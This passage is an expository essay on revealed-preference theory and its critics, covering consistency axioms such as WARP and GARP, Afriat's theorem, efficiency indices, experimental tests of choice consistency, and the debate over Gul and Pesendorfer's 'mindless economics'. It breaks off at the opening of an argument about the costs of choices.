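# Revealed preference and its critics: whether observed choices show what people want

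## What it means to treat choices as ground truth

Revealed-preference theory is a method in economics for inferring people's preferences from their choices. If a shopper takes apples when pears are available at the same price, an economist using the method infers that the shopper ranks apples at least as high as pears. The American economist Paul Samuelson proposed the idea in 1938, and it became part of standard consumer theory. Much of welfare economics, the study of whether policies leave people better or worse off, also treats those preferences as the measure of what is good for the person.

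Treating choices as ground truth means checking all other evidence of what people want against what they choose. This is contentious because a person's choices can conflict. Suppose a woman decides in the morning to eat vegetables at lunch, then orders a hamburger at a restaurant that serves both. If choices are ground truth, the order shows what she wants, and the morning's decision was only a thought. But if she had acted on that thought by booking a table at a restaurant that serves no meat, the booking would also be an observable choice, and it would favour the vegetables. Looking only at what people do does not settle the matter, because people also act to influence their later choices, a complication that Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer turned into a formal model in 2001.

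### The basic terms

An option is one of the things a person could pick, such as a vegetable dish or a hamburger, described so that picking it rules out the others. The description matters because preferences depend on what a person would do with the thing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, nobody prefers coffee to tea as such. A consumer may prefer drinking coffee to drinking tea, and a merchant may prefer stocking it. Whether someone would rather have a batch of wood or a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture.

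A menu is the set of options a person chooses from on a given occasion. The menu is {vegetable dish, hamburger} at the ordinary restaurant and {vegetable dish} at the meatless one.

A choice function C lists, for every menu the person might face, what she would pick from it. Her lunch gives one entry: C({vegetable dish, hamburger}) = {hamburger}. She can pick only what is on the menu, and she must pick something unless the menu is empty. An entry may contain more than one option if she rules out none of them. Most entries are hypothetical, since nobody faces every menu.

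A preference relation ranks options two at a time. The notation x ≽ y means that the person ranks x at least as high as y. She strictly prefers x when x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not, and she is indifferent when both hold. Economists usually require the ranking to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent, so between soup and salad she can always answer "soup", "salad" or "I don't mind". Transitivity means that if she ranks soup at least as high as salad, and salad at least as high as pasta, she ranks soup at least as high as pasta.

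Ordinal utility represents a ranking with numbers, where a higher number marks a preferred option and the size of the gaps means nothing. Soup 3, salad 2 and pasta 1 describe the same ranking as soup 300, salad 7 and pasta 1. With finitely many options, such numbers exist exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive.

Revealed preference theory infers a person's preferences from her choices. If she picks x from a menu that also contains y, an observer records that she likes x at least as much as y (x ≽ y). These records form a usable ranking only if her choices from different menus do not contradict one another, and the theory's axioms define what counts as a contradiction.

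Inferring preferences from choices can make them look complete when they are not. Someone may be unable to say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct, to take an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If she is forced to choose, she will pick one, and the observer will record a preference she did not have. Even if she declines to rule out either option, the observer cannot yet tell whether she finds them equally good or cannot compare them. One proposed test is to repeat the choice with a small bonus attached to one option. An indifferent person will now take the option with the bonus, while a person who could not compare the two will still be unable to decide. But the test works only if the observer already knows that she values the bonus, which is itself a fact about her preferences.

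### Three claims in one phrase

"Choices are the ground truth about preferences" can be a claim about what a preference is, how to find one out, or what to do once it is known. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, the philosopher Lukas Beck (2024) distinguishes the first two claims from each other and from revealed preference as a research programme, the body of techniques for fitting utility functions to choice data. An economist can use the techniques without believing either of those two claims.

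The definition claim is that a preference is only a pattern in choices. On this view, saying that the woman prefers the hamburger just means that she would choose it in certain circumstances when the vegetable dish was available. Beck classes this as a narrow kind of behaviourism, the doctrine that talk about mental states is really talk about behaviour. It is narrow because it covers only the word "preference" as economists use it in their models. An economist who holds this view can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine to white, and mean something about her own mind, without contradicting her published work.

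Most philosophers of economics have rejected the definition claim, and Beck sides with them against its recent defenders. One objection is that the claim makes explanations of choice circular. Economists often say that someone chose the vegetarian dish because she preferred it. If preferring it just means choosing it, they have said only that she chose it because she chose it. A defender can reply that a pattern across many choices is different from today's choice, and that fitting one act into a pattern tells us something. That is fair, but the pattern helps us predict her choice without telling us what caused it. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, restates the main rival view, that a preference is a person's own comparison of options, taking in everything she thinks relevant to the choice. He regards revealed-preference theory as completely untenable. The definition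 claim is most natural for things without minds. Plants, machines and institutions can behave as though they ranked their options, and a preference reconstructed from that behaviour is all that anyone could mean by their preferences.

The evidence claim is that choices are the best, or the only admissible, evidence of preference. Its strict form excludes questionnaires, psychological experiments and brain scans. Many people hold a mild version without considering the definition claim. A supermarket buyer may believe that liking dark chocolate is a state of mind, and so reject the definition claim. She may still accept the evidence claim and rely only on sales records, because she has learned that customers exaggerate in surveys how much they like it.

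The strict form needs more support than that. If preferences are states of mind, it would be strange if only choices were evidence of them. Beck observes that the definition claim can help here, because if preferences are only patterns in choice, perhaps economists need no other data. This defense seems incomplete to me, because something other than a choice can be good evidence of how a person would choose. A pollster who fully accepts the definition claim, and so thinks "prefers the mayor" means only "would vote for the mayor on the day", can still gather her evidence by asking people over the telephone.

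The authority claim is that a person's choices settle what is better for that person, or what others should provide. Unlike the other two claims, it rests on a premise about value. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe neoclassical economics, the mainstream tradition, as using the satisfaction of preferences as its standard for judging outcomes. If choices also reveal preferences, then choices become the standard.

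A treasury official who forecasts revenue from a cigarette tax does not need that standard. He can define smokers' preferences by their purchases, consult no other data, and still think the purchases leave open whether smoking is good for smokers. A person can also let someone's choice decide what others provide without treating it as the best evidence of preference. A nurse, for example, may hold that a patient's refusal of a sedative settles what the staff may give him, while being sure, after a long talk with him the night before, that the refusal is a poor guide to what he wants.

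Running the claims together makes the case for judging welfare by choices look stronger than it is, and I think this explains much of the phrase's appeal. The case has two steps: people choose what they prefer, and people are better off with what they prefer. No single meaning of "preference" makes both steps easy to accept. If preferences are defined by choices, as the definition claim holds, the first step is close to a truism. But the second becomes a bold conjecture, since it is not obvious why a pattern in someone's behaviour should be good for her. If a preference is instead an evaluation in the person's mind, the second step looks much safer, because we expect someone who prefers x to judge herself better off with x. But the first step is then in doubt, since people also choose from habit, tradition or moral principle.

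The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes from this that preferences can be judgements of welfare or the basis of choice, but apparently not both at once. That may be too strong for small purchases. When a shopper picks one brand of rice over another, her choice very probably agrees with her view of her own advantage, and an economist can treat the two as the same with little error. But their agreement is a separate fact, which her choice does not establish.

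### What people do, what they say and what they would endorse

A stated preference is the ranking a person reports when asked. If a colleague had asked the woman at eleven o'clock what she wanted for lunch, she would have said vegetables. She chose the other dish an hour later, so her revealed preference would have contradicted her stated one.

In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) point out that people have preferences even where no actual choice is possible, such as preferring one season to another or having preferences among the things they would do if they became emperor of Rome. People also prefer winning a lottery to losing it, though they can't choose the result. An observer who relies only on choices has to leave such preferences out, while one who also asks people what they prefer can include them.

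How much to trust people's answers depends on what kind of evidence an answer is. If it is a piece of behaviour, the speaker's wish for privacy, status or play-acting can shape it, which makes false answers easy to explain. But the answer is then also a choice about what to say, so someone who tells a colleague "vegetables" at eleven o'clock reveals a preference for giving that answer. If an answer is instead a report by the one person with direct access to the mind in question, it carries much more weight, but false answers are harder to explain. Neither reading fits every case, because people conceal things from interviewers but also know things about themselves that their purchase records don't show.

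A reflective preference, by contrast, is the ranking a person endorses after calm, informed consideration, including consideration of her own desires. In the lunch case, it is the ranking the woman would stand by if she knew the relevant facts, was neither hungry nor hurried, and had asked herself whether she is content to act on her craving for a hamburger. People can fail to state their reflective preferences or to act on them.

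A choice made earlier or in a calmer state is not necessarily a considered one, so a critic of revealed preference who relies on her morning decision instead of her noon one is only observing her at a different moment. She made the morning decision before she was hungry, and it may have been reflective. But she may equally have made it after reading a bad article about nutrition, or out of a shame about her weight that she would disown if she thought it over. On reflection, she might conclude that an occasional hamburger belongs to the life she wants.

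### From felt satisfaction to observed choice

Economists wanted to base their theory on choices because they were dissatisfied with an older psychology. *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory* (Hands 2007) sets out the standard account of this change before challenging parts of it. In that account, from the 1870s on, early neoclassical economists such as William Stanley Jevons treated utility as felt satisfaction that came in amounts, so one basket of goods might give a person 20 units of pleasure and another 25. People knew these amounts by introspection, which by the early twentieth century no longer counted as scientific observation. Vilfredo Pareto, and later John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen in a 1934 paper, dropped the amounts and kept only the ranking of baskets. This ranking, called ordinal utility, was enough to derive what a consumer would buy at given prices.

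In his 1938 article, Samuelson argued that economists had not taken their own criticism of utility far enough. They had conceded that they could not learn by introspection how utility behaves. Yet they still made assumptions about the rate at which a person would give up one good for a little more of another, which introspection could not justify either. He found "vestigial traces of the utility concept" in the most modern work, and set out to derive the theory of demand from restrictions on observable choices. He thought that utility, once discredited as psychology, could explain behaviour only in a circular sense. Philosophers now make the same objection to the definition claim.

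It is less clear than Samuelson's reputation suggests which of the three claims he held. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether she was better off after prices changed. If so, revealed-preference theory began with something like the authority claim. But the 1938 article opens with an argument about what economists are entitled to assume when they derive demand, which is closer to the evidence claim. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, reviews Samuelson's work as a doctoral student at Harvard and finds the usual portrait of him as a committed behaviourist misleading. Moscati argues that Samuelson advocated ordinal utility from about the middle of 1938. If Moscati is right, Samuelson did not hold the definition claim for long, if he ever held it.

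Samuelson's 1948 article "Consumption Theory in Terms of Revealed Preference" gave the idea its name ten years after it first appeared. Suppose a consumer buys basket A for £10 when basket B would have cost her £9. She could have afforded B but chose A, so she reveals a preference for A over B. With enough such observations, at well-chosen prices and for two goods, an economist can trace her indifference curves, the lines joining baskets that she ranks equally. Samuelson had questioned the standing of these curves in 1938. According to Beck, a programme that set out to do without utility and preference ended up supplying the tools for deriving utility functions from choices.

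## Consistency axioms and what they recover from choices

Economists apply the consistency axioms to records of what a person picked from short menus, like the lunches above, and of what she bought at known prices, where the menu is everything she could have afforded.

### Choices from menus

The weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) forbids a direct reversal. If menus A and B both contain x and y, and a person picks x from A and y from B, then x must also be among her picks from B. A diner who orders soup when salad is available therefore violates WARP if, on another day, she orders salad and rules out soup from a menu that has both.

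The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen split this requirement into two conditions. Under the contraction condition, if the diner picks soup from {soup, salad, pasta}, she must still pick soup when the kitchen runs out of pasta. Under the expansion condition, if she is content with either soup or salad when those are the only dishes, she must still accept both or neither when pasta is added. When her menus include every pair of options, the two conditions are equivalent to WARP. Sen later described reasonable people who break them.

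Kenneth Arrow proved in 1959 that if a person's choice function covers every finite menu, it satisfies WARP exactly when she always picks the highest option in some complete and transitive ranking. The ranking comes from her choices between pairs. It is complete because she must pick something from every pair. To see why it is transitive, suppose she picks soup over salad and salad over pasta, and then faces all three. Picking pasta would contradict her choice of salad over pasta, and picking salad would contradict her choice of soup over salad, so she has to pick soup. By the contraction condition, she then also picks soup from {soup, pasta}, as transitivity requires.

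The proof depends on the menu with all three dishes. If an observer has seen only pairs, the diner can pick soup over salad, salad over pasta and pasta over soup without breaking WARP, because no two of those menus share two dishes. Marcel Richter dealt with such gaps in 1966 with a stronger axiom, congruence, which works for any collection of menus. Suppose a chain of choices leads from x down to y, as the diner's do from soup to salad to pasta. Congruence requires that whenever she picks y from a menu containing x, she also picks x. Richter proved that a complete and transitive ranking can account for her choices exactly when they satisfy congruence. Hers violate it because she picked only pasta when offered pasta and soup.

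### Purchases at known prices

When the choices are purchases, each option is a bundle, a list of quantities such as one apple and two pears. If someone buys bundle xᵢ at prices pᵢ, she spends pᵢ·xᵢ, and another bundle xⱼ would have cost her pᵢ·xⱼ. She directly reveals a preference for xᵢ over xⱼ if pᵢ·xⱼ ≤ pᵢ·xᵢ, meaning she could have bought xⱼ with the money she spent. The preference is strict if xⱼ would have cost less, assuming she could have spent the difference on more of something she likes.

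For this kind of data, WARP requires that if she directly reveals a preference for xᵢ over a different bundle xⱼ, then pⱼ·xᵢ > pⱼ·xⱼ. This means that when she bought xⱼ, xᵢ would have cost more than she spent.

Suppose apples cost £1 and pears £2, and a buyer takes one apple and two pears, the bundle (1,2). She spends £5. Two apples and one pear, the bundle (2,1), would have cost £4, so she reveals a strict preference for (1,2). The next week the prices are swapped, and she takes (2,1). She again spends £5 when the other bundle would have cost £4. She has now revealed a strict preference for each bundle over the other, which violates WARP.

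If she swaps the purchases, the contradiction disappears. At the first week's prices she now buys (2,1) for £4, when (1,2) would have cost £5. At the second week's prices she buys (1,2) for £4, when (2,1) would have cost £5. Her choices pass the test only because the other bundle cost more than she spent each time, so they don't show which bundle she prefers. A record of purchases can pass easily if the budgets give the buyer few chances to contradict herself.

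With three goods, a buyer's choices can rank bundle A over B, B over C, and C over A without reversing the ranking of any two bundles. In this example she spends £4 each day.

| Price of an apple, a pear, an orange | She buys | Apple and orange would cost | Apple and pear would cost | Pear and orange would cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1, £2, £3 | apple and orange | £4 | £3 | £5 |
| £3, £1, £2 | apple and pear | £5 | £4 | £3 |
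| £2, £3, £1 | pear and orange | £3 | £5 | £4 |

On the first day she reveals a preference for apple and orange over apple and pear. On the second she reveals a preference for apple and pear over pear and orange, and on the third for pear and orange over apple and orange. No two days contradict each other, so WARP holds, but no ranking is consistent with all three purchases.

The strong axiom, which Hendrik Houthakker introduced in 1950, rules this out. If a chain of directly revealed preferences leads from xᵢ to a different bundle xⱼ, then xᵢ must have cost more than she spent when she bought xⱼ. Houthakker showed that consumer demand that obeys the strong axiom at all prices and incomes, and meets some technical conditions, comes from maximising a utility function. Hugh Rose proved in 1958 that with only two goods WARP already excludes the longer cycles, so the fruit example needs a third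 good, oranges.

The strong axiom is too strict about ties. Suppose apples and pears both cost £1, and a man with £5 to spend buys two apples and three pears one week and three apples and two pears the next. He may be indifferent between the two bundles, yet his choices violate both WARP and the strong axiom. They do satisfy the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). If a chain leads from xᵢ to xⱼ, GARP requires only that pⱼ·xᵢ ≥ pⱼ·xⱼ, so that xᵢ cost at least as much as xⱼ when he bought xⱼ. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) states the same condition another way, which is that a record satisfies GARP if it contains no cycle of revealed preferences in which at least one is strict.

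### Afriat's theorem

In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that if a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP, there is a continuous, increasing and concave utility function that gives each bundle on the list at least as much utility as anything else the buyer could have afforded at the time. Concave means roughly that extra units of the goods add less and less utility. If the list violates GARP, the purchases cannot all maximise the same increasing utility function.

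Afriat also gave a way to build the function. The economist looks for a utility number Uᵢ for each bundle and a positive number λᵢ for each purchase, which acts as the value of an extra pound on that occasion. For every pair of purchases the numbers must satisfy

Uᵢ ≤ Uⱼ + λⱼ(pⱼ·xᵢ − pⱼ·xⱼ).

In the contradictory fruit example, each bundle was £1 cheaper than the other on the day the buyer chose the other. The inequalities therefore require (1,2) to have less utility than (2,1), and (2,1) to have less than (1,2), so no such numbers exist. After the swap they are easy to find. Set both utilities to 4 and both values of an extra pound to 1. For a apples and b pears, Afriat's construction then gives the utility function

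u(a, b) = the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b.

At the first week's prices, any bundle that costs £4 or less has a + 2b of at most 4, so its utility is at most 4. Two apples and one pear reach that maximum. The same argument applies to the second week.

Afriat's theorem matters because it needs only finite data. Houthakker's result concerns a whole demand function, which covers what someone would buy at every possible combination of prices and income, and nobody has observed one. A computer can run Afriat's test on data from 25 shopping trips without guessing what the shopper would have bought on any others.

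Assuming that a shopper's utility function is concave adds no testable restriction, because her choices from ordinary linear budgets can never reveal that it isn't. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) uses the theorem to test more than a thousand people and makes this point in its appendix: if any utility function fits such data, the data cannot reject a well-behaved one.

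### How far a record falls short

GARP is a yes-or-no test, and one mistaken click can make a person fail it. Economists therefore measure how badly a person fails, usually with Afriat's efficiency index, also called the critical cost efficiency index. It weakens each comparison by a factor e between 0 and 1, so that buying xᵢ reveals a preference for it over xⱼ only if xⱼ would have cost no more than e times what the buyer spent. The index is the largest e at which the weakened comparisons no longer contradict one another.

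In the contradictory fruit example, the buyer spent £5 each time and could have bought the other bundle for £4. At e = 0.9, the test counts only bundles costing up to £4.50, so her choices still show two strict preferences that contradict each other. At e = 0.8, the limit is £4, exactly what the other bundle cost each time, so neither preference is strict and GARP is satisfied. Any higher value brings the contradiction back, so her index is 0.8.

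An index of 1 almost always means that the record satisfies GARP. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes an exception when a rejected bundle cost exactly what the buyer spent. Suppose apples and pears cost £1 each, and a buyer chooses one apple and three pears when two of each would also have cost £4. Later, apples cost £2 and pears still cost £1, and she pays £6 for two of each when one apple and three pears would have cost £5. These choices violate GARP. But any cut to the first budget, however small, puts two of each out of reach, so the index is still 1.

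Many economists interpret the shortfall from 1 as the share of a budget that someone wastes through inconsistency, which would be 20 percent for the buyer in the fruit example. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that the index is hard to interpret and that this reading is questionable. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defends the index as a measure of cost inefficiency, meaning that the consumer spends more than she needs to reach a given level of utility. The defence works if the buyer has a stable utility function and shops badly. If she values the two bundles equally, for instance, she paid £5 twice for something she could have had for £4. But she could have made the same purchases because her tastes changed between the two weeks, in which case she got what she wanted both times and wasted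 nothing.

Echenique also warns that the index can disagree with other plausible measures. Houtman and Maks's alternative is the largest share of a person's choices that are consistent with one another. The fruit buyer scores 0.5 because her two purchases are inconsistent with each other. Another measure is how much a trader could extract from her by buying each bundle when it is cheap and selling it to her when she will pay more. He would make £1 on each of the two bundles, or 20 percent of the £10 she spends in total. In practice, the choice of measure may matter less than these differences suggest. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, compared four indices on the same people and found an average correlation of about 0.81 between them.

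### Consistency in experiments and supermarkets

Choi and colleagues recruited 1,182 adults from a household panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person made 25 decisions on a computer, each time dividing points between a blue account and a red account that had equal chances of being the one that counted. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from round to round, so each round was like shopping at new prices. At the end, the computer picked one round at random and paid a euro for every four points in the account that counted.

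Choi and colleagues report an average efficiency index of 0.881. About 23 percent of the subjects never violated GARP, and 45 percent scored above 0.95, a threshold the economist Hal Varian had suggested for treating someone as close enough to a utility maximiser. To check that the task gave people enough chances to fail, the researchers simulated 25,000 subjects who chose at random. All of them violated GARP, and their average index was 0.659. The real subjects were therefore much more consistent than chance, though most violated GARP at least once.

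People with higher incomes and more education scored higher, and older people scored lower. Choi and colleagues also found that households were richer when the person in charge of their finances was more consistent. A score one standard deviation higher went with 15 to 19 percent more wealth, after allowing for income, education, occupation and family structure. They take this as evidence of a general ability to make good decisions. The correlation remained when they added further controls, but some other trait that helps people both to save and to do well on a computer task could still produce it.

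If the score measures a general ability, people who are consistent in an experiment should also be consistent in a shop. Chen and colleagues tested this on 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They used two years of each customer's meat and vegetable purchases, and had the same customers make 22 decisions much like the Dutch ones. The average index was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but customers' scores in the two settings were uncorrelated.

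The high supermarket average is also weaker evidence of consistent choice than it seems. Chen and colleagues held each customer's budgets fixed, shuffled her spending shares among the months 10,000 times, and counted how often the shuffled record scored higher than the real one. By the usual 5 percent standard, 77 percent of customers beat the shuffled records in the experiment, but only 23 percent did in the supermarket. A customer who spends about the same share on meat every month will score well in any order, whether or not she pays attention to prices. The supermarket data are also rougher, because the researchers had to average many products into "meat" and "vegetables" for each month, which could hide a real correlation. Even so, the result makes it harder to treat a laboratory score as a measure of how well someone chooses in general.

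More people fail tests that are stricter than GARP. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 154 subjects divided money among three assets, each paying out in a different event. The subjects knew that one event had a probability of one third, but not how the remaining two thirds were split between the other two. Only 20 subjects, or 13 percent, satisfied GARP perfectly. No subject's choices perfectly fitted expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, with the three events treated as equally likely. A person can satisfy GARP with a utility function that no particular theory of good decisions would recommend.

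### What passing the test leaves open

If a shopper's purchases satisfy GARP, Afriat's theorem guarantees that she buys as if she were maximising some utility function, but she need not have one in mind. Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti (2008), in *A Million Answers to Twenty Questions*, show how easily someone can pass the test for menus without weighing anything up. They study people who choose with a checklist, going through a fixed list of properties in order. At each step, the person discards the options that lack the property, unless all the remaining options lack it, in which case he keeps them all.

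A man chooses his lunch using a checklist of "no meat", then "hot", then "under £8". The restaurant offers a vegetable curry at £9, a salad at £6 and a hamburger at £7. The first property removes the hamburger and the second removes the salad, so he orders the curry. When the curry is unavailable, he orders the salad. He never compares two dishes overall, yet he cannot violate WARP. If he picks one dish and rules out another, his pick must have the first property that separates them. The same property will decide between them on every other menu.

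Mandler and colleagues supply a utility function for him. A dish gets 1/3 for having the first property, 1/9 for the second and 1/27 for the third. The curry scores 12/27, the salad 10/27 and the hamburger 4/27, and he always orders the dish with the highest score. An economist could use these scores to predict his lunches perfectly, although he has never calculated them himself.

The paper's own conclusion is more favourable to utility theory. It shows that choosing by checklist is nearly equivalent to maximising utility, and describes a checklist as "a fast and frugal way to maximize utility". Twenty yes-or-no properties are enough to sort options into more than a million ranks, which is a good reason to think that ordinary people could behave like utility maximisers without difficult calculations. But because the two methods are nearly equivalent, an observer cannot tell from choices alone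 which one a person is using. He would need other evidence, such as the order in which the person reads the menu, and the strict form of the evidence claim excludes that. Choi and colleagues similarly worry that subjects in their own experiment may be consistent because they use a simple rule to cope with a hard task, in which case their choices may not reveal their true ranking.

Choosing by a checklist of properties guarantees consistency only if the properties belong to the options themselves. Mandler and colleagues give the example of a shopper who first looks for cameras on the top shelf. He can choose different cameras in two shops that stock the same ones but arrange them differently.

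More than one utility function can also fit a consistent record. The swapped fruit purchases fit the function above, where utility is the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b. They fit the product a × b equally well, since someone who maximises it with £4 also buys two apples and one pear in the first week and the reverse in the second. But the two functions rank some other bundles differently. The first gives eight apples and one pear a utility of 10 and three of each a utility of 9, while the product gives them 8 and 9. More purchases at other prices would help to decide between these two functions, but any finite list of purchases leaves some comparisons undetermined. An economist who uses the fitted function to predict how the buyer would rank bundles she has never faced is therefore adding an assumption to the record.

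A perfect score also doesn't show that the choices are good for the person who makes them. In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, someone could put every point into the blue account in all 25 rounds and score a perfect 1, because she would be maximising the number of blue points. Yet in some rounds she would be accepting an even chance of 50 points when she could have had an even chance of 100. To catch such mistakes, the researchers added to each person's record a mirror image of every choice, with the colours exchanged. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. This test assumes that nobody has a reason to care which account her money comes from. That is very plausible, but the assumption comes from the researchers' understanding of what money is for, not from GARP.

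Outside the laboratory, a consistent mistake is often harder to notice. A man with high blood pressure who wrongly believes that one brand of soup is low in salt may buy it for years, respond sensibly to every change in price, and satisfy GARP. People who give in to temptation can also satisfy WARP, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's model.

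## The reasons for letting choices decide

The man who keeps buying salty soup satisfies GARP but is making a mistake. Defenders of revealed preference can admit this and still hold that economists and governments do better to rely on his choices than on anything else. Their several arguments support different claims.

### Testability and the distrust of introspection

Samuelson wrote of consumer theory in 1947 that "every assumption either places restrictions on our empirical data or is meaningless". *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) connects this remark to the logical positivists, philosophers who held that a statement has meaning only if observation can verify it. Applied to preferences, the argument is:

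1. An assumption about what someone wants has content only if some possible observation would count against it.
2. Observers can check what she chooses, but they cannot check what she finds when she looks into her own mind.
3. So an assumption about what she wants has content only if it rules out some of her possible choices.

This is an argument for the definition claim if "content" means meaning, and for the evidence claim if it means only what economists can test. Premise 1 has been useful to economists. For example, Afriat's theorem shows exactly which shopping records would refute "She maximises a utility function", a claim that sounds empty.

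There are also good reasons to distrust what people report about themselves. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, considers surveys that ask people to rate their happiness from one to seven. Suppose people use the midpoint, four, for their usual state, and add or subtract according to how they feel today. If a woman's usual level of well-being doubles, her average answer will still be four. Average reported happiness would then stay the same as a country grew richer, whatever growth did to people's well-being. Some economists have found that reported happiness does not rise with national income and concluded that growth does not make people better off, but the finding does not support that conclusion if people answer this way.

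But researchers can use physical responses, as well as self-reports, as an alternative to choices. Camerer's *The case for mindful economics* describes an experiment in which one player had private information and sent another player a message about it. The sender's pupils widened more when the message was further from the truth. The researchers didn't have to trust the sender's account of his own mind, because people don't control their pupils.

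The argument also fails to establish the definition claim. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, point out that a theory can be about more than the evidence for it. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, an economist with only sales records could have a theory about what goes on in shoppers' minds, whether or not that is the right account of preference. Dietrich and List add that what scientists can observe changes as their instruments improve, so economists have no reason to limit themselves permanently to one kind of evidence.

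### Economics as the study of choice

In November 2005 Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, gave the evidence claim its strictest modern defence. They published the essay in 2008, in a collection that also contained several replies. Their target was neuroeconomics, which uses measurements of the brain to study economic decisions. They accepted that psychology can give economists ideas for new models, but denied that evidence from psychology or neuroscience can confirm or refute a model. The argument has four steps:

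1. Economists ask different questions from psychologists and neuroscientists, and their models describe choices without describing the brain.
2. The content of an economic theory is what it implies about choices.
3. If other evidence leads an economist to a new theory, either the theory predicts different choices, and choice data can test it, or it does not, and the change is "vacuous".
4. So once economists know what a theory implies about choices, the other evidence no longer matters.

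The economist Noah Smith quotes the central passage in his Noahpinion post *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015). The conclusion is the evidence claim, restricted to economics. Dietrich and List also find a form of the definition claim in premise 2, because under that premise two theories that predict the same choices would count as the same theory.

Pesendorfer, in *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, illustrates premise 1 with two statements about risk aversion. Neuroeconomists trace much risk-averse behaviour to fear, and fear to the amygdala, a part of the brain. Economists call someone risk-averse if her utility function for wealth is concave, so that she would rather have £50 for certain than an even chance of £100 or nothing. The economists' statement is only about the gambles she accepts, so a brain scan that found no fear in her could not refute it. Econlib (2006) makes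 the same point by saying that a study of cats cannot disprove a theorem about prime numbers. But it also objects that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to separating the fields by definition. Camerer agrees, and says that a definition can't be debated.

The analogy with cats also leaves out prediction, since researchers have used brain scans to predict choices and nobody can use cats to predict primes. Gul and Pesendorfer had written that neuroeconomists had no example of using brain imaging to measure a choice parameter. Camerer answers with a study he co-wrote on ambiguity aversion, the preference for bets with known odds over bets with unknown odds. The researchers estimated each subject's aversion from choices about money and found that subjects with less aversion also had less activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. They extended this pattern to people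 with no activity there and predicted that patients with damage to the region would choose as if their parameter were 0.85. The patients' later choices gave an estimate of 0.82.

A defender can correctly reply that the prediction still had to be tested against the patients' choices. But the scans gave the researchers a forecast for people whose choices they had not yet observed, and an economist who ignored the scans would have had no basis for it. The result is a single number for a single group, so it does not show that scans are generally good at this, but it does show that evidence other than choices can help predict what people will choose.

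The same problem arises with new products. A regulator deciding whether to allow a genetically engineered food has to forecast how much people will buy before anyone can buy it. Smith gives the example of a survey of investors' expectations. If the answers help predict share prices, a theory that explains the answers has testable consequences that an economist looking only at past prices would miss. Smith concedes that in 2015 he could think of no case where neuroscience had contributed much to economics, and he describes psychology's contributions as modest but real. Gul and Pesendorfer's doubts about the usefulness of the new data had held up better than their argument for excluding it.

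Economists may not keep to the rule in their ordinary work either. Schipper (2009) argues in *How mindless is standard economics really?* that standard economics already makes meaningful use of evidence other than choices. He calls a theory based only on choice "incomplete" because standard economics has content that no general choice procedure can reveal. The Dutch researchers also went beyond choices when they assumed that their subjects did not care which coloured account paid them. Harrison and Ross argue in *The Methodologies of Neuroeconomics* that Gul and Pesendorfer arbitrarily dismiss some facts about how people process a decision and keep others.

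Mistakes are a harder case for the rule. Americans in London often look left before crossing the road, as they would at home, and step in front of a car coming from the right. Gul and Pesendorfer, as quoted by Camerer, avoid saying that such a tourist prefers to be hit. They say instead that the option of crossing only when no car is coming may be unavailable to her because of a "subjective constraint" on what she can do.

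Camerer replies that looking right is not impossible for the tourist. He compares her mistake to the Stroop task, in which people must name the colour of the ink a word is printed in. Shown the word "green" in black ink, many say "green" before correcting themselves. People get better at this task with practice and worse when they are tired or distracted, so Camerer predicts that tourists talking on the phone will make more mistakes at the kerb. An economist could write all of this into the "subjective constraint", but would need the psychology to do so. The economist would also need a reason to blame a constraint, because stepping into the road is equally consistent with not caring about being hit by a car. We rule that out because we already know that tourists want to stay alive.

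### How a model of temptation fits the rule

Gul and Pesendorfer also built the best-known economic model of temptation. The model defines temptation by the menus people choose, so it is consistent with their rule, which excludes evidence of inner struggle.

Pesendorfer credits the method to the economist David Kreps, who used it in 1979 to study the desire to keep one's options open. In standard theory, a menu is worth as much as its best option, so if a person likes menu A at least as much as menu B, adding B's options to A makes no difference to her.

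Now suppose a man has a one-half chance of winning a lottery. If he wins, buying an expensive car is worth 10 to him. If he loses, it is worth −10, because he cannot afford it. Buying nothing is worth 0 either way. A menu with only the car is worth 0 on average, and so is a menu with only "buy nothing". But a menu with both is worth 5 on average, because he can buy the car if he wins and keep his money if he loses. He therefore strictly prefers the larger menu to either smaller one. Kreps worked out which patterns of choice between menus this desire for flexibility would produce, including cases where an observer cannot see what the person is uncertain about.

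Temptation can lead a person to prefer a smaller menu. A woman who books a table at a meatless restaurant to avoid temptation picks {vegetable dish} over {vegetable dish, hamburger}. The standard theory does not allow her to strictly prefer the smaller menu, so a theory of temptation makes a new prediction that choices can test. This meets Gul and Pesendorfer's own condition for a theory with content. Their strict view of evidence therefore leaves room for psychology, as long as it affects some choice.

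### What choices cost

Many economists trust choices because they cost something. A shopper who buys a £4 bar of dark chocolate gives up whatever else she could have bought with £4, but she can tell an interviewer that she loves dark chocolate for free. This gives a simpler argument for the evidence claim:

1. Someone who chooses badly by her own lights usually bears the cost.
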